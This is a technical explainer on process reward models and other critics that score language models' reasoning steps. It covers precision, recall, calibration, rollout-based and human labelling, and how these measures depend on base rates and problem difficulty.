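# Precision, recall and calibration of critics that score reasoning steps

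## Critics of reasoning steps and what is asked of their scores

A language model working on a mathematics or programming problem usually writes its reasoning in steps, and one wrong step can make the later steps wrong. Sampling many attempts and searching among them tends to improve accuracy, but the search needs a way to choose which attempts to continue. A critic is a learned model that guides this choice by scoring a partial attempt or its latest step.

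Some critics accept many bad steps and so have low precision, which is the share of accepted steps that are good. Others reject many good steps and so have low recall, which is the share of good steps that they accept. A critic may also separate good steps from bad quite well but be poorly calibrated, with scores that are far too high as probabilities. In practice, a critic can have one of these faults without the others, and each affects a search differently, so a single measure of a critic's quality leaves out much of what its user needs to know.

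### Steps, prefixes and rollouts

A short arithmetic problem from *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing* (Tian, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is enough to define the terms. Sandy's monthly phone bill is ten times her age, and in two years she will be three times as old as Kim. The bill is 340. How old is Kim? The first step restates these relations. The second calculates that Sandy is 340/10 = 34 now and will be 36 in two years. The third solves 36 = 3(x + 2), where x is Kim's age now, and gets x = 10.

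The language model that writes these steps is called the policy, and the question together with the steps written so far is called a prefix. A rollout is one completion of a prefix to a final answer, sampled from the policy. Sampling is random, so rollouts from the same prefix can differ. A prefix's success probability is the chance that the policy reaches a correct final answer when it continues from that prefix. Suppose the policy completes the two-step prefix ten times, reaching the correct answer, x = 10, eight times and making an algebra error the other two. The estimated success probability is then 0.8.

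If the second step had doubled Sandy's age to 68 instead of adding two years, most rollouts would fail, though the policy might correct the error in a few. A stronger policy would succeed more often from either prefix. Success probability therefore depends on the policy as well as the prefix, but Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that critics do not normally receive the policy's identity as an input.

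The boundary between steps is a convention. Tian and colleagues end a step at each new line for easy school problems, but only at lines that contain a formula for harder ones. For an agent that operates a computer, a step is typically one action, such as a click or a text entry.

### Value functions, process reward models and outcome reward models

A value function is a critic trained to predict the expected final reward from a prefix. Tian and colleagues sampled 50 attempts per problem, used each attempt's final reward as the target for all of its prefixes, and minimised the squared error. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is the probability of success.

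A process reward model (PRM) is a critic trained to score each step, but PRMs differ in what they are trained to predict. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes PRMs that judge whether a step contains an error from PRMs that estimate whether the policy can complete the prefix correctly. The two kinds can disagree about the same step. The second kind predicts the same quantity as a value function. In Tian and colleagues' system, the main difference is that the value function outputs a number, while the PRM writes "True" or "False" about the last step. The training labels for both come from the same sampled attempts.

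PRMs also differ in how they produce a score. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, call a PRM discriminative if it maps the prefix directly to a number between 0 and 1, and generative if it first writes a critique of the step and then judges it. A common score for a generative PRM is the probability it assigns to "yes" relative to "no".

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores only finished attempts. Its training labels usually come from checking the final answer, so solutions that reach the right answer by wrong reasoning are labeled correct. An ORM can guide a search midway only if the partial solution is completed first, which Tian and colleagues do with a smaller, faster language model.

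The comparison between the two forms of supervision goes back to Uesato and colleagues (2022), who found that both led to similar final performance on grade-school mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, revisited the comparison with harder problems and far more human feedback. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team trained its PRM only on labels up to the first incorrect step. The best PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out test problems, choosing from up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem, and outperformed both an ORM and a majority vote.

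The PRM and the ORM had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Process supervision again outperformed outcome supervision. In both experiments, they judged a critic by the answer it selected, which tests how well it ranks finished solutions but not how many good steps it would reject in the middle of a search.

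### How a search uses the score

**Best-of-N selection** is the simplest procedure. The policy writes N complete attempts, the critic scores each, and the program returns the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step separately, so the program has to combine these scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, treating the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the minimum, the sum and the average as other common choices. For three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is about 0.41, the minimum is 0.5 and the average is about 0.77.

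**Beam search** uses the critic earlier. In each round, the program holds K prefixes and the policy writes M candidate next steps for each. The critic scores all K × M extended prefixes, and the program keeps the K best and permanently discards the rest. With K = 2 and M = 4, it discards six of the eight candidates each round.

**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) grows a tree of prefixes by repeating four phases:

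- *Selection.* The program walks down from the question, at each node taking the child with the highest sum of average value so far and a bonus for having had few visits. A classic bonus is C√(2 ln N / n), where n counts visits to the child, N counts visits to its parent, and C sets how much the search explores.
- *Expansion.* At the end of the walk the policy writes several new next steps.
- *Simulation.* The program continues from a new prefix to a final answer. In the variant that Kim and colleagues describe, it follows the step with the highest critic score each time.
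- *Backpropagation.* The program adds the attempt's score to the running total of every prefix along the path and raises their visit counts by one.

A low early score does less damage in tree search with an exploration bonus than in beam search, because the bonus grows while a prefix goes unvisited and the search can return to it. The critic may also combine several scores. Tian and colleagues score a prefix by adding, with equal weights, the value function's estimate, the process reward model's score and the outcome reward model's average score on rollouts.

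Step critics are now used well beyond mathematics. Zheng and colleagues list uses in code generation, image-and-text reasoning, robotics, medicine, finance and agents that browse the web. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains one for proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. Much recent work trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using step scores to identify which steps in a long attempt led to the result. For question answering with document retrieval, *PRO-Step* (2026) combines a PRM with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected steps without reinforcement learning. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) scores agents' steps with a general-purpose model that returns probabilities, instead of training a dedicated critic.

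A critic used for training can use evidence that a critic used for search lacks, such as the actions that follow the one being scored. In *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) score each action of a computer-operating agent after the attempt is over, so the scores can take later actions into account but can't be used to stop the attempt.

Some developers train models without a separate step critic. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) derives step weights for search agents from the policy's own self-distillation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 used only outcome rewards, while the belief that OpenAI's reasoning models used process reward models (PRMs) is inferred from published research, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them.

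### Dropping, ranking and deciding how much to compute

Pruning means dropping a prefix so that the search never continues it. A program that prunes by threshold accepts a step whose score is at or above the threshold and drops the prefix otherwise. The distance between the score and the threshold doesn't matter, so with a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 have the same effect.

Ranking needs no threshold. Best-of-N selection just picks the highest-scoring attempt, and Park and colleagues note that any transformation that keeps the order of the scores leaves the ranking unchanged. Beam search also prunes, keeping only the K highest-scoring prefixes, so it can drop a good prefix because K others scored higher or keep a bad one because the rest scored lower.

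Deciding how much to compute is more demanding because the size of the score now matters. A few samples from a prefix will probably include a correct answer if half of all rollouts succeed, but will probably all fail if only one in twenty does. If a critic scores both prefixes at 0.5, the program will stop too soon on the second. Li and colleagues' PRM outputs a success probability and a separate estimate of how reliable that probability is, and they use both to decide when to stop sampling.

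Some rules combine these uses. Kim and colleagues abandon a whole tree search once every prefix at its edge scores below the threshold for an acceptable answer. They multiply step scores, so an attempt's score can only fall or stay level as steps are added, and no continuation can bring it back above the threshold. The abandoned search could still have held a correct answer, and how likely that is depends on how often the critic gives good steps low scores.

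### Accepted or rejected, good or bad

Once a threshold is set, every scored step is either accepted or rejected and either good or bad, which gives four cells. A step is good if it counts as positive under the labelling rule in use. In this example, a step counts as positive if a human judges it correct. Six of ten steps are good, and the critic accepts five steps, four of them good.

| | Good step | Bad step | Total |
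|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 (true positives, TP) | 1 (false positive, FP) | 5 |
| Rejected | 2 (false negatives, FN) | 3 (true negatives, TN) | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Four ratios follow from the cells:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 4/5 = 0.80.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 1/4 = 0.25, the share of bad steps that the critic accepts.
- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all steps = 6/10 = 0.60, the share of all scored steps that are good.

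Precision is meaningful relative to the base rate. A critic that accepted all ten steps without judging them would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.60, so a precision of 0.80 is a gain of 0.20 over having no critic.

Authors do not agree on which class is positive. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026), a false positive is an instruction to turn back from a state that could still lead to a solution. If good steps are the positive class, the same error is a false negative. Other papers report specificity, the share of bad steps that the critic rejects, which equals one minus the false positive rate.

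The same model can score quite differently on these measures depending on its prompt. Shang and colleagues ran GPT-5 as a critic of computer-use actions under two prompt templates. Precision was 72.7% with the first template and 83.7% with the second, while recall fell from 92.3% to 64.8% and the false positive rate from 38.4% to 14.0%. These differences would matter a great deal to a search that prunes, but overall accuracy, the share of all actions judged correctly, fell only from 77.7% to 74.9%.

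### What calibration asks

A critic is calibrated if its scores, read as probabilities, match observed frequencies. About 70% of the steps that a calibrated critic scores at 0.7 turn out to be good. If the critic predicts the probability of success, its scores must match the share of rollouts that succeed.

Precision, recall and the false positive rate describe decisions made at a threshold, while calibration describes the scores themselves. In the ten-step example, the critic might score each of the five accepted steps at 0.8 and each of the five rejected steps at 0.4, with a threshold of 0.5. Four of the accepted steps and two of the rejected ones are good, so on this tiny sample the scores exactly match the frequency of good steps in each group. A second critic scores the same two groups at 0.99 and 0.7, with a threshold of 0.9. It accepts the same five steps, so every ratio above is unchanged,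 but its scores are too high by 0.19 for the accepted steps and 0.30 for the rejected ones. The expected calibration error and the Brier score are the usual measures of such gaps.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a critic that compares coding agents' attempts at the same point. Over 500 attempts, its mean score rose from 0.431 after ten steps to 0.852 after a hundred, although the attempts and their final results were the same throughout. A calibrated critic's mean would have stayed near the share of attempts that succeeded. The critic can still rank attempts of equal length, but a score of 0.8 does not correspond to the same chance of success at every length. Park and colleagues found more generally that PRMs for mathematics often overestimate success, most of all with weaker policies and on hard problems unlike their training data.

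Tian and colleagues measured their two step critics on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The value function had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.79. The PRM accepted more of the good steps, with a recall of 0.90, but its precision was 0.62 and its calibration was much worse. In their appendix on critic performance, they give neither the threshold nor the rule for counting a step as good, and precision and recall both depend on that rule.

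## Deciding what a good step is and labelling steps

Researchers use one of two rules to decide whether a step is good. The first requires the step to be logically correct, meaning free of errors in fact, calculation and inference. The second requires the policy to reach the correct final answer when it continues from that step. The two kinds of PRM described earlier differ in which of these they predict.

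### Two events that a score can predict

Suppose a policy without a calculator has to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The answer is 1. Here are four possible first steps, with invented success probabilities.

| First step | Correct? | Success probability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 leaves remainder 2, so use 2¹⁰⁰ instead | Yes | 0.90 |
| 7¹⁰⁰ = 7⁵⁰ × 7⁵⁰, so work out 7⁵⁰ and square it | Yes | 0.05 |
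| 7 leaves remainder 3, so use 3¹⁰⁰ instead | No | 0.70 |
| 7¹⁰⁰ leaves the same remainder as 7 × 100 | No | 0.02 |

The squaring step is true, but it commits the policy to working out a 43-digit number and then squaring it, which this policy rarely manages. The remainder-3 step is false, but the policy may correct it a line later. Even if it doesn't, it can still reach the right answer, because 3⁴ = 81 leaves remainder 1 and so 3¹⁰⁰ does too. A good critic of correctness would therefore give the squaring step a high score and the remainder-3 step a low one, while a good critic of success would do the reverse.

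If the policy gets a calculator, the squaring step's success probability rises from 0.05 to nearly 1, but its correctness doesn't change. Success labels therefore apply only to the policy that produced them and go out of date when a developer retrains or replaces it. Correctness labels stay valid for any policy, although a critic trained on them may still do badly on solutions written in an unfamiliar style.

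Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the term "PRM" for critics that judge whether a step is correct and use "value model" for critics that predict success. They object that much earlier work trained critics on success labels and then expected them to find errors.

### Human labels up to the first error

A human labeller marks the steps of a solution correct, in order, until one contains an error, then marks that step incorrect and stops. Training on PRM800K follows this pattern. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that labelling stops there because it becomes unclear what "correct" means after the first error. For example, if a solution wrongly claims that 7 leaves remainder 3, the next line may say that 3⁴ leaves remainder 1. That is true, but it no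 longer has any bearing on 7¹⁰⁰, so two careful labellers could disagree about whether to mark it correct.

The label for a whole solution is then a single number, the position of the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues write out how a critic learns from it. If the critic gives step t a probability r(t) of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step j is

r(1) × r(2) × … × r(j − 1) × (1 − r(j)),

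and the probability of no error is the product of all the r(t). For three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the first error falls at step 1 with probability 0.10, at step 2 with probability 0.18 and at step 3 with probability 0.504, which leaves 0.216 for no error. Training raises the probability of the position that the labeller marked. Steps after it don't enter the formula.

When labelling stops at the first error, good steps dominate the training data even when most solutions are flawed. For example, a ten-step solution with an error at step 4 contributes three good steps, one bad step and six steps with no label. The critic also never trains on a prefix that already contains an error, although it has to score the later steps whenever a search accepts a bad one.

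### Hard and soft labels from rollouts

Human labelling is slow and expensive, and *Math-Shepherd* (2023) popularised a substitute that needs only problems with known final answers. For each step of a sampled solution, the program cuts the solution off after that step, samples N rollouts from the prefix and compares their final answers with the known one. It then turns the results into one of two labels:

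- *Hard label:* 1 if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0.
- *Soft label:* the fraction of rollouts that reach the correct answer.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. These are called Monte Carlo labels because they estimate a probability by random sampling. *Math-Shepherd* used hard labels on about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to competition problems from MATH. Its critic could then be an ordinary language model that outputs one of two markers, "has potential" or "no potential". These names are accurate because the procedure doesn't check whether the step is right. It doesn't require the step to be readable either. *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) applies the same two formulas to a model whose reasoning steps are vectors of numbers instead of text.

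Hard labels often mark weak prefixes as good. If a prefix has success probability p, all N rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the prefix gets a good label with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p = 0.1 and eight rollouts, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57.

| Success probability | Labelled good, 8 rollouts | Labelled good, 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% |
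| 0.10 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.25 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.50 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

More rollouts don't fix this, because they push the hard label towards "success is possible at all", which is true of almost any prefix. A soft label equals the success probability on average however many rollouts go into it, but it is noisy when there are few. With eight rollouts, its standard deviation is about 0.11 when the success probability is 0.1 and 0.18 when it is 0.5. The same noise distorts calibration figures that use rollouts as the observed outcomes.

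Hard labels, which mark a step good if any rollout from it succeeds, can give a critic of correctness an inflated base rate. Suppose 60 of 100 steps are correct, with a 0.6 probability that each rollout succeeds, and 40 are wrong, with a probability of 0.1. Eight rollouts per step label essentially all 60 correct steps good, along with about 23 of the wrong ones, so the base rate appears to be 0.83 instead of 0.60.

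A critic trained on these labels can be worse than the labels themselves. The usual training loss for yes-or-no labels is lowest when each score matches the frequency of good labels among similar steps. A critic that learned to recognise the 40 wrong steps perfectly would therefore score all of them at about 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, it would accept every one, giving a false positive rate of 1 and a precision of 0.60, no better than having no critic. Its precision would appear to be 0.83 if it were measured against fresh hard labels instead of actual correctness.

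Hard labels can also mark correct steps as bad. When the problem is hard for the policy, a correct step may have a success probability of only 0.05. With eight rollouts, such a step is labelled good 34% of the time, so a critic that matched the label frequencies would score it at 0.34 and reject it.

Zhang and colleagues found that critics got worse at both selecting answers and finding errors as steps needed more successful rollouts to be labelled correct. They used 3 million training examples with eight rollouts per step, and raised the required fraction of successes by one eighth at a time. They recommend labelling a step correct if any rollout succeeds. A stricter rule may hurt because it rejects many correct steps along with the wrong ones. If each rollout from a correct step has a 0.3 probability of success, the step has a 94% chance of at least one success in eight, but only a 19%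 chance of four or more.

### Judges, reference solutions and agreement

A language model can also judge each step. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to analyse the solution paragraph by paragraph, recalculate where necessary, and stop at the first error. The output has the same form as a human label and also records whether the step is correct. This method needs no rollouts, but the model's mathematical weaknesses can lead to wrong labels.

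Giving the judge a reference solution to compare with may help. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) does this with a worked solution. For each step, the judge identifies the relevant parts of the reference, the question or the other steps, explains whether the step is right, and then labels it, in a single pass. On MATH this took about 4,600 tokens per solution, compared with 10,600 for rollout labelling.

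Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, have the judge check each solution 16 times without a reference. They label each step with the majority verdict, then keep one check that agrees with the majority on every step, so that the critic can also learn from that check's written explanation.

Agreement between labelling methods can serve as a filter. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of 860,000 solutions. A critic trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on the unfiltered rollout labels.

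Filtering also made hard labels clearly better than soft labels for both answer selection and error finding, whereas the two had performed about equally before. Zhang and colleagues argue that a soft label below 1 on a completely correct step blurs the distinction the critic is supposed to learn. This argument applies to a critic that judges correctness, but a label below 1 on a correct step may be exactly right for a critic that predicts success.

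However, filtering by agreement drops many of the cases where correctness and success differ, such as the squaring step and the remainder-3 step, because rollouts and judges tend to disagree on them. The critic therefore gets little training on the steps where it matters whether it predicts correctness or success.

### Which labels make the better critic

Zhang and colleagues trained critics on four sets of labels and tested them on best-of-8 selection across seven mathematics benchmarks and on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which human experts marked the first error. The ProcessBench F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the critic finds the first error with the share of error-free solutions that it accepts as correct. The middle columns below show these two shares for Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench.

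| Labels | Solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | Errors found, Omni-MATH | Correct solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Judge, own data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| Human, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

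On Zhang and colleagues' own data, the judge's labels gave an F1 score 6.4 points higher than labels from rollouts. This is the cleanest comparison, because only the labels differed. Human labels did better still with less than a third as much data, but they were for different solutions, so some of their advantage may not be due to the labels.

However, ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, which rollout labels aren't designed to measure. A critic that predicts success is right to score the remainder-3 step highly, but ProcessBench counts that score against it. This mismatch matters most on solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step. On these, a critic trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% of cases, while one trained from the same base model on *Math-Shepherd* data found it in 3.8%.

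The labels rank differently under best-of-8 selection, with Zhang and colleagues' own rollout labels first, but only 1.6 percentage points separate the best from the worst. A majority vote with no critic scored 66.2%, higher than all four. This test is very weak evidence about which labels are better.

Rahman and colleagues compared ways of using a judge model to label steps. They trained 14-billion-parameter critics on about 63,000 checked solutions per method, with the same 32-billion-parameter judge for each. A single check per solution gave an F1 score of 63.9 on ProcessBench, and step-by-step voting raised it to 67.5. Showing the judge the correct final answer gave 66.4. Their explanation is that the judge anchors on that answer, so it passes flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and faults sound ones when it is wrong.

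They also annotated 75 solutions (788 steps) without seeing the synthetic labels. Labels from voting matched theirs on 89% of steps, and labels from a single check matched on 76%. They report no agreement figure for the labels made with the answer visible, so the anchoring explanation is plausible but untested.

If each check were independently right 76% of the time on every step, a majority vote of 16 would be right on about 98% of steps, rather than the observed 89%. The shortfall suggests that the judge gets some steps wrong nearly every time, and more votes from the same model won't correct those. The agreement figures don't show whether the remaining disagreements are good steps labelled bad or bad steps labelled good.

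### Which way the labels err

Rizvi and colleagues separated the two kinds of error. They labelled 56 MATH solutions and 30 GSM8K solutions by hand and compared these labels with those from two automatic methods. One was their own reference-guided method, and the other was rollout labelling in the style of *Math-Shepherd*, which they call tree search. On MATH the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 76.2% and 76.4%.

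Precision and recall distinguish them. In the table, a step is good if the human labeller called it correct, and the labels themselves are scored as if they were a critic's output. Recall divided by precision is the number of steps labelled good for each good step. The last column gives this number per 100 good steps.

| Labels | Reference steps needed to judge the step | Precision | Recall | Labelled good per 100 good steps |
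|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference-guided | One | 0.72 | 0.84 | 117 |
| Reference-guided | Several | 0.65 | 0.81 | 125 |
| Rollouts | One | 0.83 | 0.67 | 81 |
| Rollouts | Several | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64 |

Reference-guided labels overstate the number of good steps here, while rollout labels understate it. Rollouts missed nearly half of the good steps that required several reference steps to judge. This is the opposite of the inflation in the 100-step example above, probably because the policy was weak. Rizvi and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3 8B, a small open model that solved only 21.2% of MATH problems after fine-tuning. Such a model may fail in all eight rollouts from many correct prefixes.

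The same split appears between Zhang and colleagues' two rollout-trained critics on Omni-MATH. The one trained on *Math-Shepherd* data accepts nearly all solutions, including flawed ones, while the one trained on their own data rejects almost half of the correct solutions. The two datasets differ in their problems and policies, so the cause is uncertain, but rollout labels can't be assumed to always lean towards "good". A developer can find out which way a particular set leans by labelling a few dozen solutions by hand, as Rizvi and colleagues did, though the second decimal place of an estimate from so small a sample is unreliable.

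Since the two methods make opposite errors, Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining them. Keeping only the steps that both label good should raise precision, and keeping every step that either labels good should raise recall.

### Scoring correctness and success separately

A critic doesn't have to choose one event. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built a critic called BiRM with two outputs on top of one language model. The first predicts whether each step is correct and learns from the verdicts of DeepSeek-V3 acting as judge. The second predicts success from the current prefix and learns from eight rollouts per step. During a search, the program combines the correctness scores of all steps so far into one number g, for example by multiplying them, and ranks prefixes by

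f = g + β × h,

where h is the predicted success probability and β sets its weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the cost remaining.

With β = 1 and accurate scores, the remainder-2 step would get about 1 + 0.90 = 1.90, the squaring step 1.05 and the remainder-3 step 0.70. The sum ranks the sound and promising step first, but it is not a probability, so a program that needs a probability has to use h alone.

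In beam search with a budget of 100 samples, a policy based on Llama-3.1 8B solved 46.1% of a 500-problem MATH test set when guided by BiRM, and 42.3% when guided by a critic that scores only correctness. With Qwen2.5-7B, the results were 62.5% and 60.7%. Chen and colleagues report each critic's best result over several beam widths, so a user who must fix the width in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

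They also found that, on a benchmark of step errors, the correctness critic was better at detecting errors in early steps and the success critic in later ones, while BiRM beat both throughout. This makes sense if the policy can often recover from an early error, so that the error barely lowers the chance of success, whereas a late error usually makes the answer wrong.

For the success output, soft labels were slightly better than hard ones in best-of-512 selection with Qwen2.5-7B (63.4% against 62.8%), whereas Zhang and colleagues found hard labels better after filtering. Which label is better appears to depend on the event the critic is meant to predict.

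### Matching the event and the labels to the use

**Pruning.** When a search drops a prefix, it loses the chance that continuing would have succeeded. The critic should therefore usually predict success, using rollouts from the policy that will run the search. Dropping the squaring step loses little, while dropping the remainder-3 step loses a 70% chance of a right answer. Hard labels can be adequate if the aim is to drop only hopeless prefixes. A prefix with success probability 0.5 fails all eight rollouts only 0.4% of the time, so a bad label is strong evidence of a poor prefix, although a good label is weak evidence of a promising one. Soft labels let the developer change the cut-off after labelling.

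Correctness is the better target when someone will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof, or when one critic has to score steps from several policies. Human labels or voted judge labels are best for this target, and the agreement filter is a cheaper option that cleans up rollout labels.

When a critic ranks finished attempts, the choice of event matters less because there are no future steps to predict. In best-of-N selection with Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three benchmarks, Chen and colleagues' correctness critic and a critic trained on rollout labels both scored 66.3%, and BiRM scored 68.3%.

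How step scores should be combined depends on the labels. It makes sense to multiply the probabilities that individual steps are correct, but multiplying probabilities of eventual success counts the same risk repeatedly, because each one already covers the rest of the solution. Zhang and colleagues found that rollout-trained critics selected better answers using only the last step's score, while critics trained on human or judge labels did better with the product or the minimum.

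Partial solutions are harder to rank by correctness alone, because several candidates may all be correct. When Zhang and colleagues used their largest correctness critic to pick the best of eight candidate steps at each point, the policy averaged 66.6%, almost the same as the 66.5% from an outcome reward model choosing among eight finished attempts. For this reason, they suggest adding a value model, which is in effect what BiRM does.

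**Deciding how much to compute** requires the success probability itself, so the labels should be soft and come from the policy that will do the sampling. If a prefix has a success probability of 0.1, the policy needs 22 samples for a 90% chance of at least one correct answer. A critic that had learned hard-label frequencies would score the same prefix at 0.57. Three samples would then seem sufficient, but they would succeed only 27% of the time. A correctness score doesn't help either, because the squaring step is correct but would need 45 samples.

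## Measuring precision and recall

Most mistakes in measuring precision and recall come from choices made before counting the accepted and rejected steps, or from applying the results to problems unlike those in the test.

### The procedure

1. *Fix the positive class.* Write down which steps count as positive and under which labelling rule, for example "steps that a human judges correct".
2. *Fix the threshold on held-out data*, meaning labelled problems that play no part in the final test.
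3. *Score every step in the test set.* If the search will show the critic only the prefix, the test should too.
4. *Count the four cells* (TP, FP, FN and TN) and calculate the ratios from them.
5. *Resample whole problems* to find out how far the ratios could move by chance.

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a critic look better than it is, because the threshold partly fits chance patterns in that data. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) needed thresholds for two critics from the developer Skywork that output numbers. They chose the threshold that gave the best score on the grade-school problems and used it for all four of the benchmark's subsets. This slightly inflates the grade-school results but not the results on the three harder subsets.

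When resampling to estimate confidence intervals, a program has to draw whole problems because steps from the same problem are not independent. For example, a critic that misreads a problem may reject every step of a correct solution. The program draws problems at random with replacement until it has as many as the test set, keeps all the steps of each, and recalculates precision and recall. It repeats this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the values for each metric form its 95% confidence interval.

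If each problem contributes m steps and the critic's errors within a problem have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the steps were independent. With ten steps per problem and ρ = 0.3, that factor is 3.7. A recall of 0.90 on 1,000 good steps then has a 95% margin of about ±0.036, compared with ±0.019 for independent steps. To compare two critics, the program should evaluate both on the same resampled problems and compute a confidence interval for the difference in precision or recall.

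### Which class is positive

In the ten-step example from the introduction, the critic accepted four good steps and one bad one, and rejected two good steps and three bad ones. The same counts give different precision and recall if "error" is the positive class.

| | "Good" is positive | "Error" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning a good step | False negative | False positive |
| Keeping a bad step | False positive | False negative |
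| Precision | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low.

Some papers treat good steps as the positive class and others treat errors as positive, so "high recall" can mean that a critic keeps most good steps or that it catches most errors. A developer who wants to avoid pruning good steps could misread the term and pick the wrong critic. Recall for errors equals one minus the false positive rate when good steps are the positive class, but calculating precision for errors also requires the base rate.

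Some benchmarks combine the two conventions. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) calculates F1 with good steps as positive and "negative F1" with errors as positive, then takes a weighted sum called the PRMScore. Ordinary F1 alone would be misleading because the benchmark's solutions average 13.4 steps, of which only 2.1 are bad. A critic that accepted every step would have an F1 of about 0.91 and a negative F1 of zero. However, Song and colleagues chose the weights to separate models as much as possible, so a five-point gap in PRMScore can't be converted directly into a number of misjudged steps.

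### Precision and the base rate

Precision can be calculated from recall R, the false positive rate F and the base rate b. Out of n steps, bn are good and the critic accepts bRn of them. The other (1 − b)n are bad and it accepts (1 − b)Fn of those. Dividing the accepted good steps by all accepted steps gives

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F).

With R = 0.9 and F = 0.2, precision is 0.72/0.76 ≈ 0.95 at a base rate of 0.8, but only 0.18/0.34 ≈ 0.53 at a base rate of 0.2. The critic accepts the same fractions of good and bad steps in both cases, but at the lower base rate there are more bad steps for it to accept by mistake.

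The formula is simpler in odds, the ratio of good steps to bad. The odds among accepted steps equal the odds among all steps multiplied by R/F. Here R/F is 4.5, so odds of 4 to 1 become 18 to 1, while odds of 1 to 4 become 1.125 to 1. To raise odds of 1 to 4 to 18 to 1 with the same recall, the critic would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.2 to 0.0125.

A high base rate can also make weak critics look good. The table below applies the formula to recall and false positive rates from Song and colleagues' results, at their benchmark's base rate of about 0.84 and at 0.2. ReasonEval-7B and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B are dedicated PRMs, while the other two are general language models given a prompt.

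| Critic | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at b = 0.84 | Precision at b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Gemini-2-thinking | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts 87% of bad steps, yet its precision of 0.85 would look respectable in a paper that omitted the base rate.

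### From easy problems to hard ones

Precision measured on easy problems doesn't carry over to hard ones. The policy makes more mistakes on hard problems, so the base rate falls. Recall and the false positive rate usually get worse too, because hard problems are harder for the critic to judge. Putting the new base rate into the formula therefore corrects only part of the error.

ProcessBench illustrates the second effect. Its subsets range from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). For each subset, Zheng and colleagues report the two shares behind the benchmark's F1 score. The figures here are for Skywork-PRM-7B and for a critic the team trained on PRM800K.

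| Subset | Skywork-PRM-7B: errors found | Skywork-PRM-7B: flawless passed | PRM800K critic: errors found | PRM800K critic: flawless passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.8% | 82.9% | 53.1% | 95.3% |
| MATH | 43.8% | 69.2% | 48.0% | 90.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 17.9% | 31.9% | 35.7% | 87.3% |
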